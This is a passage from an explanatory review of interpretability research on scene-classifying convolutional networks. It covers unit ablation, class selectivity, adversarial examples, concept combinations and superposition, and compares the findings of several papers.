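In his thesis, Bau, the experiment's first author, reports that removing unit 208, which responds to people wearing hats, damages accuracy on "baseball field" and "construction site". These places do not look much alike, but people in both wear something on their heads. Damage to two dissimilar classes is better evidence of the unit's concept than damage to one, because an explanation has to fit both. Bau suggests that the network may have become blind to baseball hats and construction helmets. He also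 calls this kind of evidence "circumstantial", because nobody can ask a classifier what it perceives once a unit is gone. He is thus more cautious about the use of concepts than the article's talk of object detectors would suggest.

### Important units and clear labels

Some units match a concept well and others match nothing. To see whether this is related to importance, Bau and colleagues counted the classes for which each unit is among the four most important. Units that are important to many classes have the highest IoU with their concepts, so by this measure they are more interpretable than units that are important to one class or none.

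One explanation is that a unit that helps identify many scenes must respond to something those scenes share, usually an object with a name. But a unit that helps identify only one scene can respond to any mixture of colours, shapes and layout that distinguishes that scene.

The measure itself may also produce part of the pattern, because a concept that covers less than 0.04% of all pixels cannot reach the IoU needed for a match. An object that appears in only one class and fills a tenth of every photograph there covers 0.027% of all pixels, so even a perfect detector of it would count as uninterpretable. Trees and floors don't have this problem because they occur in many classes. Adjusting the threshold to each concept's frequency would show how much of the connection remains.

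If the connection is real, it limits how much of a decision named units can explain. Many scenes would share the units with the clearest labels, and the features that distinguish a scene from the most similar ones would more often lie in units that nobody can name.

### Turning a ski resort into a bedroom

Ablation is a crude intervention because it turns off a unit for every photograph. Bau and colleagues also studied a much finer one, the adversarial attack. In one example, an invisible change to the pixels made the classifier label a ski resort as a "bedroom".

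They used a method that Carlini and Wagner published in 2017. In its usual form, it looks for the change *δ* to a photograph *x* that minimises

‖*δ*‖² + *c* × max(0, max *Z*ₖ(*x* + *δ*) − *Z*ₜ(*x* + *δ*))

where *Z*ₜ is the network's score for the target class, here "bedroom", and the inner maximum runs over the scores *Z*ₖ of all other classes. The first term keeps the change small. The second is above zero for as long as any other class outscores "bedroom", and the constant *c* sets the balance between the two. The calculation uses only pixels and final scores, so it has no access to the importance ranking or the concept labels.

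Bau and colleagues attacked 1,000 images in this way, with various wrong classes as targets, and measured how much each unit's peak activation (the highest value in its map) changed. Peak activation changed most in the units that ablation had ranked most important to the original class and to the target class.

Two very different procedures therefore pick out the same units, which makes it less likely that the ranking is a by-product of setting outputs to zero. The agreement is not very surprising, however, because an attack that must keep its changes small will get the most from units that strongly influence the two scores involved, and the importance ranking lists such units. The comparison also uses only the peak of each map, one of 196 values, and the size of the change without its direction.

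The attack is weaker evidence that the units detect the concepts they are named after. Bau and colleagues interpret the example as a network tricked into detecting beds, heads and sofas that are not there. But to a person, the original and altered pictures look the same. If a change that no one can see strongly activates a "bed" unit, then the unit responds to a pattern of pixels that usually accompanies beds but can occur without them. The label "bed" describes the unit's behaviour on ordinary photographs but not on altered ones, where the network's decision still depends on the unit even though there is no bed.

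### Other networks

The main article reports the removal experiment for one set of trained weights and one layer. As of October 2026, no published study appears to have repeated it on a newer scene classifier by ranking the units for each class, removing the top ones and testing those alone. The article's code applies labelling more widely than removal. One script, *dissect_all.sh*, runs network dissection on all 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16 and on layers of AlexNet and ResNet-152, but it removes no units.

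In the closest later work, Zhao and Zhang (2021) study a similar question but rank the units differently. They order units by importance to each class without first removing them, using a form of entropy calculated with tools from algebraic topology, the mathematics of shape and connectedness. They then remove the units one by one and report what they call a phase transition in the network's accuracy and loss, the quantity that training minimises. Other ablation experiments have covered designs such as ResNet-101 and MobileNetV2, but those networks were trained to name the objects in ImageNet, so "snow" or "bed" is closer to a final label than to an intermediate feature used to reach one.

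The number 20 may not hold for other network designs either. The last block of ResNet-152 has 2,048 units, compared with 512 in VGG-16's conv5_3, and it includes connections that skip some layers. The VGG-16 result doesn't show whether a class in ResNet-152 would depend on the same number of units, the same fraction or a much larger fraction.

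## Second view: a unit's selectivity does not show its importance

Bau and colleagues first found the units that a class depends on, then looked up their labels. Researchers had more often picked out units that respond strongly to one kind of image and assumed that the network relies on them. *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) tested this assumption on three networks. Units that responded selectively to one class mattered no more to overall performance than other units, and in one network they mattered less.

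### Measuring class selectivity

For each test image, Morcos and colleagues averaged a unit's activation map into one number, and then they averaged these numbers within each class. Class selectivity compares the class with the highest average, *μ*ₘₐₓ, with the mean over all the other classes, *μ*ᵣₑₛₜ:

selectivity = (*μ*ₘₐₓ − *μ*ᵣₑₛₜ) / (*μ*ₘₐₓ + *μ*ᵣₑₛₜ)

A hypothetical unit that averages 6.0 on ski resorts and 1.5 on the other classes has a selectivity of (6.0 − 1.5) / (6.0 + 1.5), or 0.6. A unit that responds equally to every class scores 0, and a unit active for only one class scores 1.

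The index measures selectivity for classes, whereas network dissection labels units with concepts. Suppose a bed unit averages 5 in each of ten scene classes that contain beds and 0.5 in the other 355. Its selectivity is 0.78. A tree unit that averages 5 in 200 classes and 0.5 in the other 165 has a selectivity of only 0.26, although it may detect trees just as cleanly as the bed unit detects beds. A low score can therefore mean a unit responds to nothing in particular or detects something common. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that a unit with a little information about every class would score low. They also say they did not measure selectivity for features, so their results may not carry over to units that respond to snow or beds.

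### Removing selective units from three networks

None of the three networks was a scene classifier. One was a small fully connected network for handwritten digits. Another was an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The third was a 50-layer ResNet for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

The researchers mainly wanted to know why some networks do well on new images while others only memorise their training data. They trained some networks on images with shuffled labels, which a network can learn only by memorising them. These networks lost accuracy faster than normally trained ones as the researchers removed more units. Similarly, among 200 networks trained on CIFAR-10 without shuffled labels, the five that did best on new images withstood the removal of units better than the five that did worst. Heavy reliance on individual units thus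 looked like a sign of poor learning, so it was puzzling that so many studies had focused on highly selective units.

Morcos and colleagues tested whether selective units matter more by removing units one at a time and measuring how much the loss on test images rose. They compared this damage with selectivity using Spearman's correlation, which runs from +1, when two rankings agree perfectly, to −1, when one reverses the other. For the digit network the correlation was 0.095, so selectivity was almost unrelated to importance. For CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. In the ImageNet network, removing highly selective units did no more damage than removing others.

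The CIFAR-10 figure is weaker evidence about a late layer like conv5_3 than it seems. When the team calculated the correlation for each layer separately, early layers accounted for nearly all of the negative relationship, and later layers showed none. Combining the layers may also have strengthened the correlation. Units in early layers are less selective, and removing them does more damage, so a negative correlation could appear in the combined data even if selectivity and importance were unrelated within every layer.

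Earlier work on compressing networks had found that the sum of the absolute values of a unit's weights is a good predictor of its importance. Morcos and colleagues found that selectivity had no correlation with this sum in the ImageNet network and a negative one in the CIFAR-10 network. They concluded that studying highly selective units may be a misleading way to understand a network. They did not claim that all units matter equally or that importance is unpredictable.

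### The reply: damage to single classes

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), several of whom had helped develop network dissection, replied in the same year with *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*. They argued that the loss over all classes is the wrong measure of a specialised unit's effect. They trained AlexNet and ResNet18, an 18-layer network, on ImageNet and on the 365 scene classes of Places, then removed units and recorded the change in accuracy for each class.

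Their main example is unit 115 in conv5, the last convolutional layer of the AlexNet scene classifier. The images that activate it most strongly show beds. Removing it lowers overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy falls by 23 points on "youth hostel" and 15 on "bedroom". Overall accuracy is the average of the 365 class accuracies, so a fall of 0.2 points amounts to about 73 points summed over all classes. These two classes account for 38 of those points, or roughly half, though this share is inexact because the overall figures are rounded.

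Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls has an even larger effect. Accuracy on the class "waterfall" falls by 50 points, and accuracy on "fountain" and "hot spring" also drops. The bed unit is better evidence that networks build scenes out of objects, because a bed is only part of a youth hostel, while "waterfall" names both the object and the scene.

Removing a single conv5 unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points for over half of the units, but no single removal lowered overall accuracy by as much as one point. With 365 classes, the largest drop would be fairly big by chance alone, but probably not more than 10 points. Zhou and colleagues report 200 validation photographs per class. If removing a unit randomly changed whether 4% of photographs were classified correctly, with as many gains as losses, the worst-hit class would typically lose about 4 points.

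The team then removed several units one at a time, each time choosing the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Removing five units lowered the class's accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing units at random made almost no difference. Average class accuracy started at 50.6%, so removing ten of the layer's 256 units eliminated most of the network's accuracy on a typical class. The later ski-resort experiment showed a similar dependence on a few units in VGG-16.

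This procedure retests the remaining units after each removal, so it can find units that become important only once others are gone. However, Zhou and colleagues apparently chose the units using the same validation photographs they used to measure the damage, so some of the 28 and 40 points may reflect luck in the choice.

### Does selectivity predict which class suffers?

Zhou and colleagues also correlated the damage with several properties of each unit. They conclude that removing more selective units does less harm to overall accuracy, although they report a positive correlation between class selectivity and "overall accuracy drop", which would normally mean more harm. They also treat a negative correlation as a sign of greater harm to single classes. Both interpretations make sense if the plots show a drop as a negative number, so that a loss of 23 points counts as −23.

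| Selectivity compared with | Sign of the correlation | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Change in overall accuracy | Positive | Selective units do less harm overall |
| Change in the worst-hit class | Negative | Selective units do more harm to one class |

On this reading, Zhou and colleagues confirm the result of Morcos and colleagues for overall accuracy but find the reverse for individual classes. The sum of a unit's absolute weights predicts damage to both. A unit's IoU with a concept also correlates with damage to the worst-hit class, but less strongly than class selectivity does. Zhou and colleagues suggest that units that match a concept contribute to many classes, which fits the later finding that units important to many scenes match their concepts best.

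The researchers also tested whether a unit's properties predict which class is harmed most by removing it. They trained five AlexNets on scenes from different random starting weights, fitted a simple classifier to the conv5 units of three networks, and tested it on those of the other two. The classifier predicted the right class for 38.67% of units from their IoU with each concept alone, 38.08% from class selectivity, and 38.28% from the correlation between a unit's output and the predicted class probabilities.

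These figures are far above chance, so knowing what a unit responds to helps a lot in predicting which scene depends on it. This is some of the most direct evidence that concept labels and importance are connected. But the prediction was wrong for about three units in five. Zhou and colleagues also write that concepts predicted better than the other two properties, but the differences are too small to support this. They come to only two or three of the 512 conv5 units in the two test networks combined.

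### Random directions, dropout and batch normalisation

Removing any direction in the layer, not just a unit, might severely reduce accuracy on some class. To check this, Zhou and colleagues rotated the layer's axes at random, as in the network dissection experiment, removed one of the new axes and then undid the rotation. In both AlexNet and ResNet18, removing an original unit generally did more damage to its worst-hit class than removing a random direction. The difference in overall accuracy was tiny. Individual units therefore have a special role in these networks, at least compared with random directions.

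The strength of this role depends on training. Dropout sets randomly chosen units to zero in each training step, so that the network cannot rely on any one of them. When Zhou and colleagues applied it to half of the conv5 units at a time, removing any single unit from the trained network did much less damage to the class it affected most. The layer also had far fewer interpretable units, as measured by network dissection. Overall accuracy was 2% lower. Removing units from the preceding layer, conv4, now did more damage to single classes, so the specialisation had partly moved to a layer without dropout.

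Morcos and colleagues tested whether dropout protected the digit network against losing units. Networks trained with 10%, 20% or 30% of their units randomly switched off coped well when up to that share was removed. When more were removed, the networks that had memorised shuffled labels lost accuracy quickly, perhaps because they had stored only enough copies of their information to withstand the dropout used in training.

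Both groups found that batch normalisation makes networks less dependent on individual units. Morcos and colleagues reported that it lowers class selectivity while increasing the information that each unit carries about the classes as a whole. Zhou and colleagues added batch normalisation to all five convolutional layers of AlexNet and reached similar accuracy, but removing a unit did less damage to the class most affected by its removal.

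### Why both papers can be right

Overall accuracy and class accuracy can rank two units in opposite orders. In the following example, the bed unit has only the two losses reported for "youth hostel" and "bedroom", and the general unit is invented.

| Removed unit | Classes harmed | Loss in the worst class | Loss in overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bed unit | 2 of 365 | 23 points | 0.1 points |
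| General unit | All 365 | 0.3 points | 0.3 points |

The general unit is three times as important as the bed unit when importance is measured by overall accuracy, but the bed unit matters far more for explaining why a photograph was labelled "youth hostel".

This arithmetic does not explain the whole disagreement. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, so if removing a unit lowered accuracy on one class by 23 points and left the other classes unchanged, overall accuracy would fall by 2.3 points. That drop would be much easier to see than the same damage averaged over 365 classes. Yet Morcos and colleagues found no link between selectivity and importance even in the later layers of their CIFAR-10 network. Neither paper separates the possible causes. One is batch normalisation, which they used by default in their convolutional networks, whereas the standard AlexNet in the reply had none. Another is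 that several units may carry the same information. A third is that they measured loss rather than accuracy, and loss can rise without any label changing.

The reply is the more relevant of the two papers for a scene classifier's last convolutional layer, because it tests such a layer and measures single classes. The warning from Morcos and colleagues still applies to anyone who infers a unit's importance from its selectivity alone.

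### Training networks with less selectivity

Ablation cannot show whether a network could have learned to do equally well without selective units. To find out, Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, changed the training itself. They added a term for selectivity to the loss:

loss = −log *p* − *α* × *S*

Here *p* is the probability that the network gives to the correct class, and *S* is the average class selectivity of its units, taken first within each layer and then across layers so that layers with many units do not dominate. *S* excludes the output layer because that layer has to be selective. The constant *α* penalises selectivity when negative and rewards it when positive, and its size sets how strongly.

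For example, if the network gives the correct class a probability of 80%, the first term is 0.22. With *α* = −1 and an average selectivity of 0.35, the second term adds 0.35, for a total of 0.57. Training can now reduce the loss by making the correct class more probable or by making the units less selective.

They trained ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of small photographs, and trained ResNet20 and a network similar to VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. They ran each setting with 20 random seeds.

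| Network | Average selectivity | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.35 → 0.22 | 51.6% → 53.6% |
| ResNet18 | 0.35 → 0.12 | No measurable change |
| ResNet20 | 0.22 → about 0.09 | No measurable change |
| ResNet20 | 0.22 → about 0.01 | About 2 points lower |
| VGG-16 type | 0.35 → about 0.07 | About 0.5 points lower |
| VGG-16 type | 0.35 → 0.03 | About 1 point lower |

Rewarding selectivity, by contrast, lowered accuracy even at the weakest setting Leavitt and Morcos tried. In ResNet18, accuracy eventually dropped to about 25%. They conclude that selective units are neither necessary nor sufficient for good performance, and that ordinary training can produce more selectivity than is useful.

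Penalizing selectivity in single units might simply shift it to combinations of units. To test this, Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the set of directions with the highest class selectivity. On average over the layers, even these directions became less selective as the penalty grew, so the selectivity had not simply shifted. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the most selective directions stayed about as selective as before, whatever the strength of the penalty. Combinations of units near the output therefore still carried class information, as one would expect in layers that are about to produce a label.

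Penalising only the last three layers also gave less favourable results. Accuracy rose by less than half a point in ResNet18, and only under a weak penalty, while it fell in ResNet20. Leavitt and Morcos infer that selectivity is less necessary in early layers than in late ones. Because conv5_3 is a late layer, the averages for whole networks probably overstate how easily a scene classifier could do without selective units in that layer.

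### Using selective units and needing them

Removing the bed unit shows that one trained AlexNet uses it to recognise youth hostels. Training with the selectivity penalty shows that another network of the same size could reach similar accuracy with less selective units. The second result does not contradict the first, because it concerns what a different network could do.

Tracing an existing classifier's decisions to particular units requires only evidence that this network uses them. The success of a differently trained network does not make that explanation wrong, but it limits how far the explanation generalises. Researchers who find a few interpretable units that one VGG-16 uses to identify ski resorts cannot assume that another scene classifier will have them, even if it is equally accurate.

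The penalty experiments have two limitations. Leavitt and Morcos report accuracy over all classes, so the average could stay the same while accuracy rose for some classes and fell for others. They also penalised selectivity for classes, not for concepts. A tree unit that is active in half of all scenes has fairly low class selectivity, so a network trained with a mild penalty could keep it.

*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020), a position paper from the same year, proposed a test that would address concepts directly. If a network needs units that detect a feature, removing them should lower accuracy on images that contain the feature, and removing more selective units should lower it more. If the network relies more on combinations of units, removing a combination that represents the feature should do more damage than removing single units. For a snow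 unit, the test would compare how much accuracy falls on snowy and snowless photographs of the same scene class when the unit is removed, then repeat the comparison with the best available "snow" direction.

### Selective units early in training

If networks can do without much of their selectivity, it is unclear why training produces it. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) tracked ResNet-50 networks over 90 epochs (full passes through the training images) on ImageNet. They divided each network's convolutional layers into four modules. Selectivity rose sharply in all four during the first epoch. It fell within a few epochs in the first three modules but stayed high in the last.

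They then removed units at different points in training, either in random order or starting with the most selective. In the first three modules, removing selective units was most harmful early in training, though removing random units always did more damage. In the last module, removing selective units always did more damage than removing random ones.

To test whether the early peak is useful, Ranadive and colleagues applied a strong penalty on selectivity to the first three modules. Networks penalized from the start learned much less well. Networks penalized from the end of the first epoch or later did almost as well as normal ones, and those penalized only for the first four epochs caught up by about the twentieth. The researchers describe the selective units that remain in the early and middle layers as vestiges of the start of training. They suspect that these units provide a crude shortcut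 from image to label early in training, but they have not established the mechanism.

A network can need selective units while it learns, even if they contribute little to its decisions once training is finished. The last module, which corresponds most closely to conv5_3, behaves differently. The result there also seems to conflict with Morcos and colleagues, who found no relationship in later layers. However, they removed one unit at a time, while Ranadive and colleagues removed more and more units together, so copies of a removed unit could no longer compensate for its loss.

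Results were the opposite in the fully connected layers, which follow the last convolutional layer. Kanda, Sasaki and colleagues (2020) report in *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks* that deleting object-selective units improved classification. Importance therefore depends on the layer as well as the unit.

### Work since 2025

No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated either of the 2018 experiments on a scene classifier, but recent work still refers to the disagreement. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) contrasts the two papers by their measures, one based on class selectivity and the other on the loss of accuracy per class. It then examines a different question, whether large individual weights are the important ones.

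Several experiments on other kinds of network support the class-level reply. In *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026), switching off 26 units that an audio model shared between "classical" and "jazz" affected music classification more than switching off random units did. In *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026), suppressing the 10% of units most selective for faces impaired face recognition, and activating 15% of the face units made the model report faces for nearly every input. This model arranges similar units close together on a sheet, so its selective units may be easier to isolate than those of an ordinary classifier.

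Other results support the warning against judging a unit's importance by how strongly it responds. *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions* (2026) identifies 36 units that respond selectively to speckle, a grainy image noise, but restoring those units did not improve reconstruction. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) examines a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. In its late layers, the features that responded most strongly to a class were no longer the ones that pushed the network towards that label, and some pushed it away. Those features are learned combinations rather than single units, so the result does not contradict the finding about the bed unit. It does show that a strong response can be misleading even close to the output, where selectivity had seemed most reliable.

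## Third view: concepts are spread over many units

On the third view, a network usually codes a concept with several units, and each unit usually helps to code several concepts. Both sides of the dispute over selectivity assume instead that single units are the things to label, rank and remove. Network dissection examines one unit at a time, and the rotation experiment used only random combinations of units, so neither tests the third view. In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) searched for good combinations and measured how much better they do than single units.

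### More concepts than units

Supporters of this view start by arguing that a layer has far fewer units than there are concepts that might help a network interpret a complicated scene, so combinations of units must code at least some concepts. The last convolutional layer of AlexNet has 256 units, and the image collection that Fong and Vedaldi used has labels for 1,189 usable concepts, or 4.6 per unit. The 2020 version of network dissection tested the 512 units of VGG-16's conv5_3 layer against 1,825 concepts, or 3.6 per unit.

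The argument is incomplete because people compiled these lists, and a classifier that only has to tell 365 scenes apart could ignore most of the 1,825 concepts on them. Network dissection matched units in conv5_3 to only 93 of the concepts, which would be few enough for each to have its own unit. But the method examines units one at a time, so it would miss any concept represented only by a combination of units. The counts make shared units plausible, but only an experiment can show whether they exist.

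### Fitting a combination

Fong and Vedaldi learned one weight per unit for each concept and used the weighted sum to perform two tasks. The first was segmentation, which means marking where in an image the concept appears. At each position *p* they computed

*M*(*p*) = σ(Σ *w*ₖ × [*a*ₖ(*p*) > *T*ₖ])

where *a*ₖ(*p*) is the output of unit *k*, *T*ₖ is the unit's top-0.5% threshold, as in the 2017 version of network dissection, and the square bracket equals 1 if the output exceeds it and 0 if not. The function σ squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. A position counts as part of the concept if the result is above one half, which happens when the weights of the active units add up to more than zero.

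Suppose the weights for "snow" are +2 for a snow unit, +1 for a unit that responds to white surfaces and −1.5 for a cloud unit. A patch of snow that activates only the white unit scores +1, so the combination detects it. A white cloud activates the white and cloud units and scores −0.5, so the combination excludes it. The snow unit alone would have missed the patch of snow, and the white unit alone would have included the cloud.

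For comparison, they picked the single unit with the highest IoU on the training images and scored both methods on separate images. They computed the IoU only on images that contain the concept, so neither method lost points for responding to images without it.

The second task was classification, or telling whether the concept appears anywhere in the image. They averaged each unit's activation map into one number before weighting it. To see how many units a concept needs, they kept only the units with the largest weights, positive or negative, and learned new weights for those. This method doesn't try every possible set of units, so a smaller set might do equally well.

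### How many units a concept needs

The main tests used an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, not on scenes. On average, combinations of units did better than single units on both tasks, starting from the first layer. For some colours, they did up to four times as well.

A single unit is also a combination, with a weight of one for itself and zero for the rest. A well-fitted combination should therefore never do worse than the best single unit, and a small advantage means little. In the last convolutional layer, however, combinations matched or beat the best single unit for only 88.1% of concepts in classification and 75.7% in segmentation. Fong and Vedaldi attribute the failures to the difficulty of learning weights for concepts with few training examples and for objects that cover less than 1% of the image.

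Classification accuracy levelled off by about 50 units for most kinds of concept, and at about 15 for scenes. Segmentation performance peaked at 8 units for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Fifty units are a fifth of this layer and 16 are a sixteenth, so "several units" covers a wide range. The segmentation figures are coarse because the experiment tried 8, 16 and 32 units but nothing in between. For parts and materials, performance fell with more than 8 units. Extra units can't remove information, so the drop probably reflects unstable training, as Fong and Vedaldi suggest, and the true number may be higher.

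For 82% of the 682 concepts with outlines, a unit's weight in the last layer was significantly correlated with its own IoU for the concept. So the combinations rely most on the units that network dissection would also have picked out, and the other units cover what those miss.

The best single units for "dog" and "train" each had an IoU of zero on many images that contained the object, often because the unit's output never exceeded the threshold. Fong and Vedaldi also ranked the remaining images by IoU and looked at one from each tenth of the range. For dogs and airplanes, the region that the combination marked made sense in most of these images, even in the lowest tenth, while the single unit's region made sense only in higher tenths. A unit can therefore be correctly labeled and still not help explain a particular photograph.

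These experiments measure what someone can read out of a layer by fitting weights to its units. The network's later layers have different weights, so those layers may ignore some of the 50 units that help detect a concept, or use them for something else.

Fong and Vedaldi also tested conv5_3 of a VGG-16 trained on Places365, the same design, layer and training data as in the ski-resort experiment. They report that combinations of units did two to four times as well as single units in the networks trained with labels, including this one, and five to six times as well in networks trained without labels. These multiples must refer to segmentation, since balanced classification accuracy starts at 50% and can't rise fivefold. So the advantage of combinations isn't limited to AlexNet or ImageNet. But the counts of 8, 16 and 50 units come from AlexNet, and the number of conv5_3 units that code "snow"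 could be quite different.

### Units that serve several concepts

Fong and Vedaldi counted how often each unit was the best single unit for a concept. In the first layer, about 15% of units were the best for at least 20 concepts in segmentation and at least 30 in classification. In most layers, many units were never the best for any concept.

Some of this sharing is inevitable. Every concept has a best unit, even if that unit detects it poorly. The first layer has only 64 units for 682 outlined concepts, so each unit is the best one for an average of 10.7 concepts. A unit that responds to blue will be the best available detector of sky, sea and swimming pools, even though it doesn't represent any of them specifically.

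Later layers have more informative examples. Unit 66 in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet responds to sheep, horses and cows, which are three separate concepts on the researchers' list, but it seems to detect one broader concept, the torso of a farm animal. In 2017 Bau and colleagues found similar units in GoogLeNet, another convolutional network, trained on Places365. One responded to horses and dogs, and another to white ellipsoids and jets. They described these units as generalising a concept, which is reasonable if the second unit detects smooth, white, elongated shapes.

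*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a unit in InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The network was trained on ImageNet. No broader concept seems to cover all three, and the researchers call such units polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. To check for a hidden common feature, they used feature visualisation, which adjusts the pixels of an image to make a unit respond as strongly as possible. The resulting images contained eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, not a blend of the three.

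Polysemantic units make it much harder to trace a decision. If a unit with five meanings feeds into another unit with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, and no one can tell from the weight which ones matter. After thousands of hours of studying units, Olah and colleagues still believe that most units or other directions are understandable. They don't estimate how many units are polysemantic.

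### Superposition

Olah and colleagues found that InceptionV1 mixes cars with dogs after it has already separated them. One layer has a clean car unit, which responds to windows at the top of its input region and wheels at the bottom. The next layer has no such unit and spreads the car information over several units that mainly detect dogs. This suggests that the polysemantic units are not an accident of training failing to separate the two concepts.

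They call this superposition and suggest that it saves units. As long as cars and dogs don't appear together, later layers can distinguish which of them activated a shared unit, so the network can represent cars without dedicating a unit to them.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tested whether training produces this arrangement by itself. They built very small networks that squeeze a list of features through a narrower layer and then try to recover it:

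*h* = *Wx* and *x*′ = max(0, *W*ᵀ*h* + *b*)

Here *x* lists the strength of each feature, *h* is the narrow layer, and each column of *W* is the direction that stores one feature. Each feature is absent with a fixed probability, called the sparsity, and otherwise has a random strength between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared error in *x*′, with more weight on some features than on others.

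With five features and a layer of two dimensions, the outcome depended on sparsity:

- When features were always present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three.
- At 80% sparsity, it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions.
- At 90% sparsity, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

A pentagon's five directions are 72 degrees apart, so they overlap. If each has length one, a fully present feature also produces a false reading of 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees) for each of its two neighbours and −0.81 for each of the other two. With *b* at −0.31, the rule that turns negative values into zero removes all four false readings and leaves the true one at 0.69. But if two features that are not neighbours are fully present together, both of their readings become zero, and the absent feature between them gets a reading of 0.31.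 Such errors do little harm if features rarely occur together, which is why sparsity is so important. Without the rule about negative values, the false readings would remain, and Elhage and colleagues found that a linear network never stores more features than it has dimensions.

Superposition could occur in a scene classifier even though scene photographs contain many objects at once. A convolutional layer has separate values for each position, and Elhage and colleagues point out that most positions in an image don't contain any given feature, such as a curve or a dog's head. This argument is weaker for conv5_3 than for early layers, because each position in conv5_3 depends on most of the photograph.

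This first toy network has no meaningful units, since rotating its narrow layer changes nothing. Elhage and colleagues therefore built a second one that sets negative values in the narrow layer to zero as well, as VGG-16 does. They gave it ten features and five units:

| How often each feature is present | What the units code |
|---|---|
| 50% or more | One feature per unit |
| 20% to 50% | Three units code one feature each; two units share three features |
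| About 12% | One unit codes one feature; four units share six features |
| 4% or less | Every feature is a pair of units |

Five units form exactly ten pairs, so in the last row each unit helps to code four features. In the middle rows, one network contains both clean and polysemantic units. This fits both the airplane unit in VGG-16 and the cat-and-car unit in InceptionV1. It also fits the rotation experiment, because units can match concepts much better than random directions do, even when many concepts are spread over small groups of units.

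Elhage and colleagues trained 1,000 networks for each setting and showed the one with the lowest error, so a typical network may be less tidy. They call it "very unclear" how far the results apply to real networks.

"Toy Models of Superposition" also found that as superposition formed, toy networks became more than three times as vulnerable to adversarial attacks, because small changes to many overlapping features can add up to a large false reading for one of them. This might help explain how an invisible change to a photograph of a ski resort activated units for beds. But the paper only tentatively extends the result to real networks, and it notes that adversarial attacks have other good explanations.

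### What happens when one unit goes

To see why superposition matters for ablation, suppose a layer has two units and represents three concepts. Snow activates unit 1, water activates unit 2, and white walls activate both, at 0.7 each.

| Concept | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | After zeroing unit 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 1 | 0 | (0, 0) |
| Water | 0 | 1 | (0, 1) |
| White walls | 0.7 | 0.7 | (0, 0.7) |

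Zeroing unit 1 erases snow and leaves water unchanged. It also halves the squared length of white walls, from 0.7² + 0.7² = 0.98 to 0.49. The remaining vector, (0, 0.7), is identical to water at 70% strength, so the later layers might treat a white wall as faint water.

If one scene class depends on snow and another on white walls, removing unit 1 would damage recognition of both classes. Someone who looked only at the unit's strongest responses would call it a snow unit. That label would explain the damage to the first class but not the second.

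Removing a direction instead of a unit doesn't avoid the problem. If we subtract from every activation its component along the white-wall direction, that concept disappears, but snow and water each lose half of their squared length. When concepts overlap, removing one this way always alters at least one other.

### Measuring polysemantic units

The cat-and-car unit is one example that researchers found by inspection. Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, tried to measure the property automatically in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. For each unit they took the 50 image patches that activated it most and described each patch with CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text. They then sorted the patches into two to five clusters and calculated three scores:

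- *S*: how clearly the clusters separate.
- *Q*: how well the clusters line up with the image classes.
- *D*: how clearly one phrase fits each cluster better than the next-best phrase does.

They compared each score with what chance would produce, converted it to a scale on which chance is 0.5, and multiplied the three results. A unit at chance on all three scores therefore gets 0.125, and only a unit with high values on all three comes close to 1.

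Units in the last group of layers scored much higher than those in the previous group. One high-scoring unit responded about equally often to vertical, column-like structures and to foliage, while a low-scoring one responded consistently to dog faces.

Gupta and Kumar then tested ten high-scoring units by swapping image patches. When they replaced the patch that most activated a unit with another from the same cluster, the unit's output rose by 0.15 on average, relative to its usual range. A patch from the unit's other cluster, or from an unrelated unit, lowered the output. Putting a matching patch elsewhere in the image barely changed the output.

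The test shows that the content of the patch affects the unit, but the drop in the unit's output is puzzling. If a unit responds strongly to both columns and foliage, replacing one with the other should keep its output high. The drop may mean that a patch has to fit its surroundings, or that the two clusters don't activate the unit equally. The test also measures only the unit's output, so it doesn't show how either cluster affects the network's answer.

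The index has more serious problems. To find the chance level for *S*, Gupta and Kumar rotated the patch descriptions at random, but rotation preserves the distances between them and so can't break up clusters. They also give two different figures for how well the index separates real units in the last group from chance, 0.987 in a table and 0.599 in the text, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. The ranking of units depends heavily on the number of patches used, and the rankings based on 30 and on 50 patches have a correlation of only 0.41. The index may help to find candidates for closer study, but it doesn't establish how common polysemantic units are.

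Polysemantic units would not prove superposition. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey mainly about language models, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call superposition "a hypothesis, not an established fact" in large language models. They cite Lecomte and colleagues (2024), who found that polysemantic units formed even though the network had enough units for all its features. Sparse autoencoders rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set. Their success does not prove superposition either, because such methods can find interpretable features without it.

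Barez and colleagues also define a polysemantic unit more strictly than Olah and colleagues did. The unit must respond strongly to two distinct concepts, and changing those responses must affect the network's behaviour for both. The clusters in the ResNet-50 units are evidence only for the first condition.

### The first view's answer

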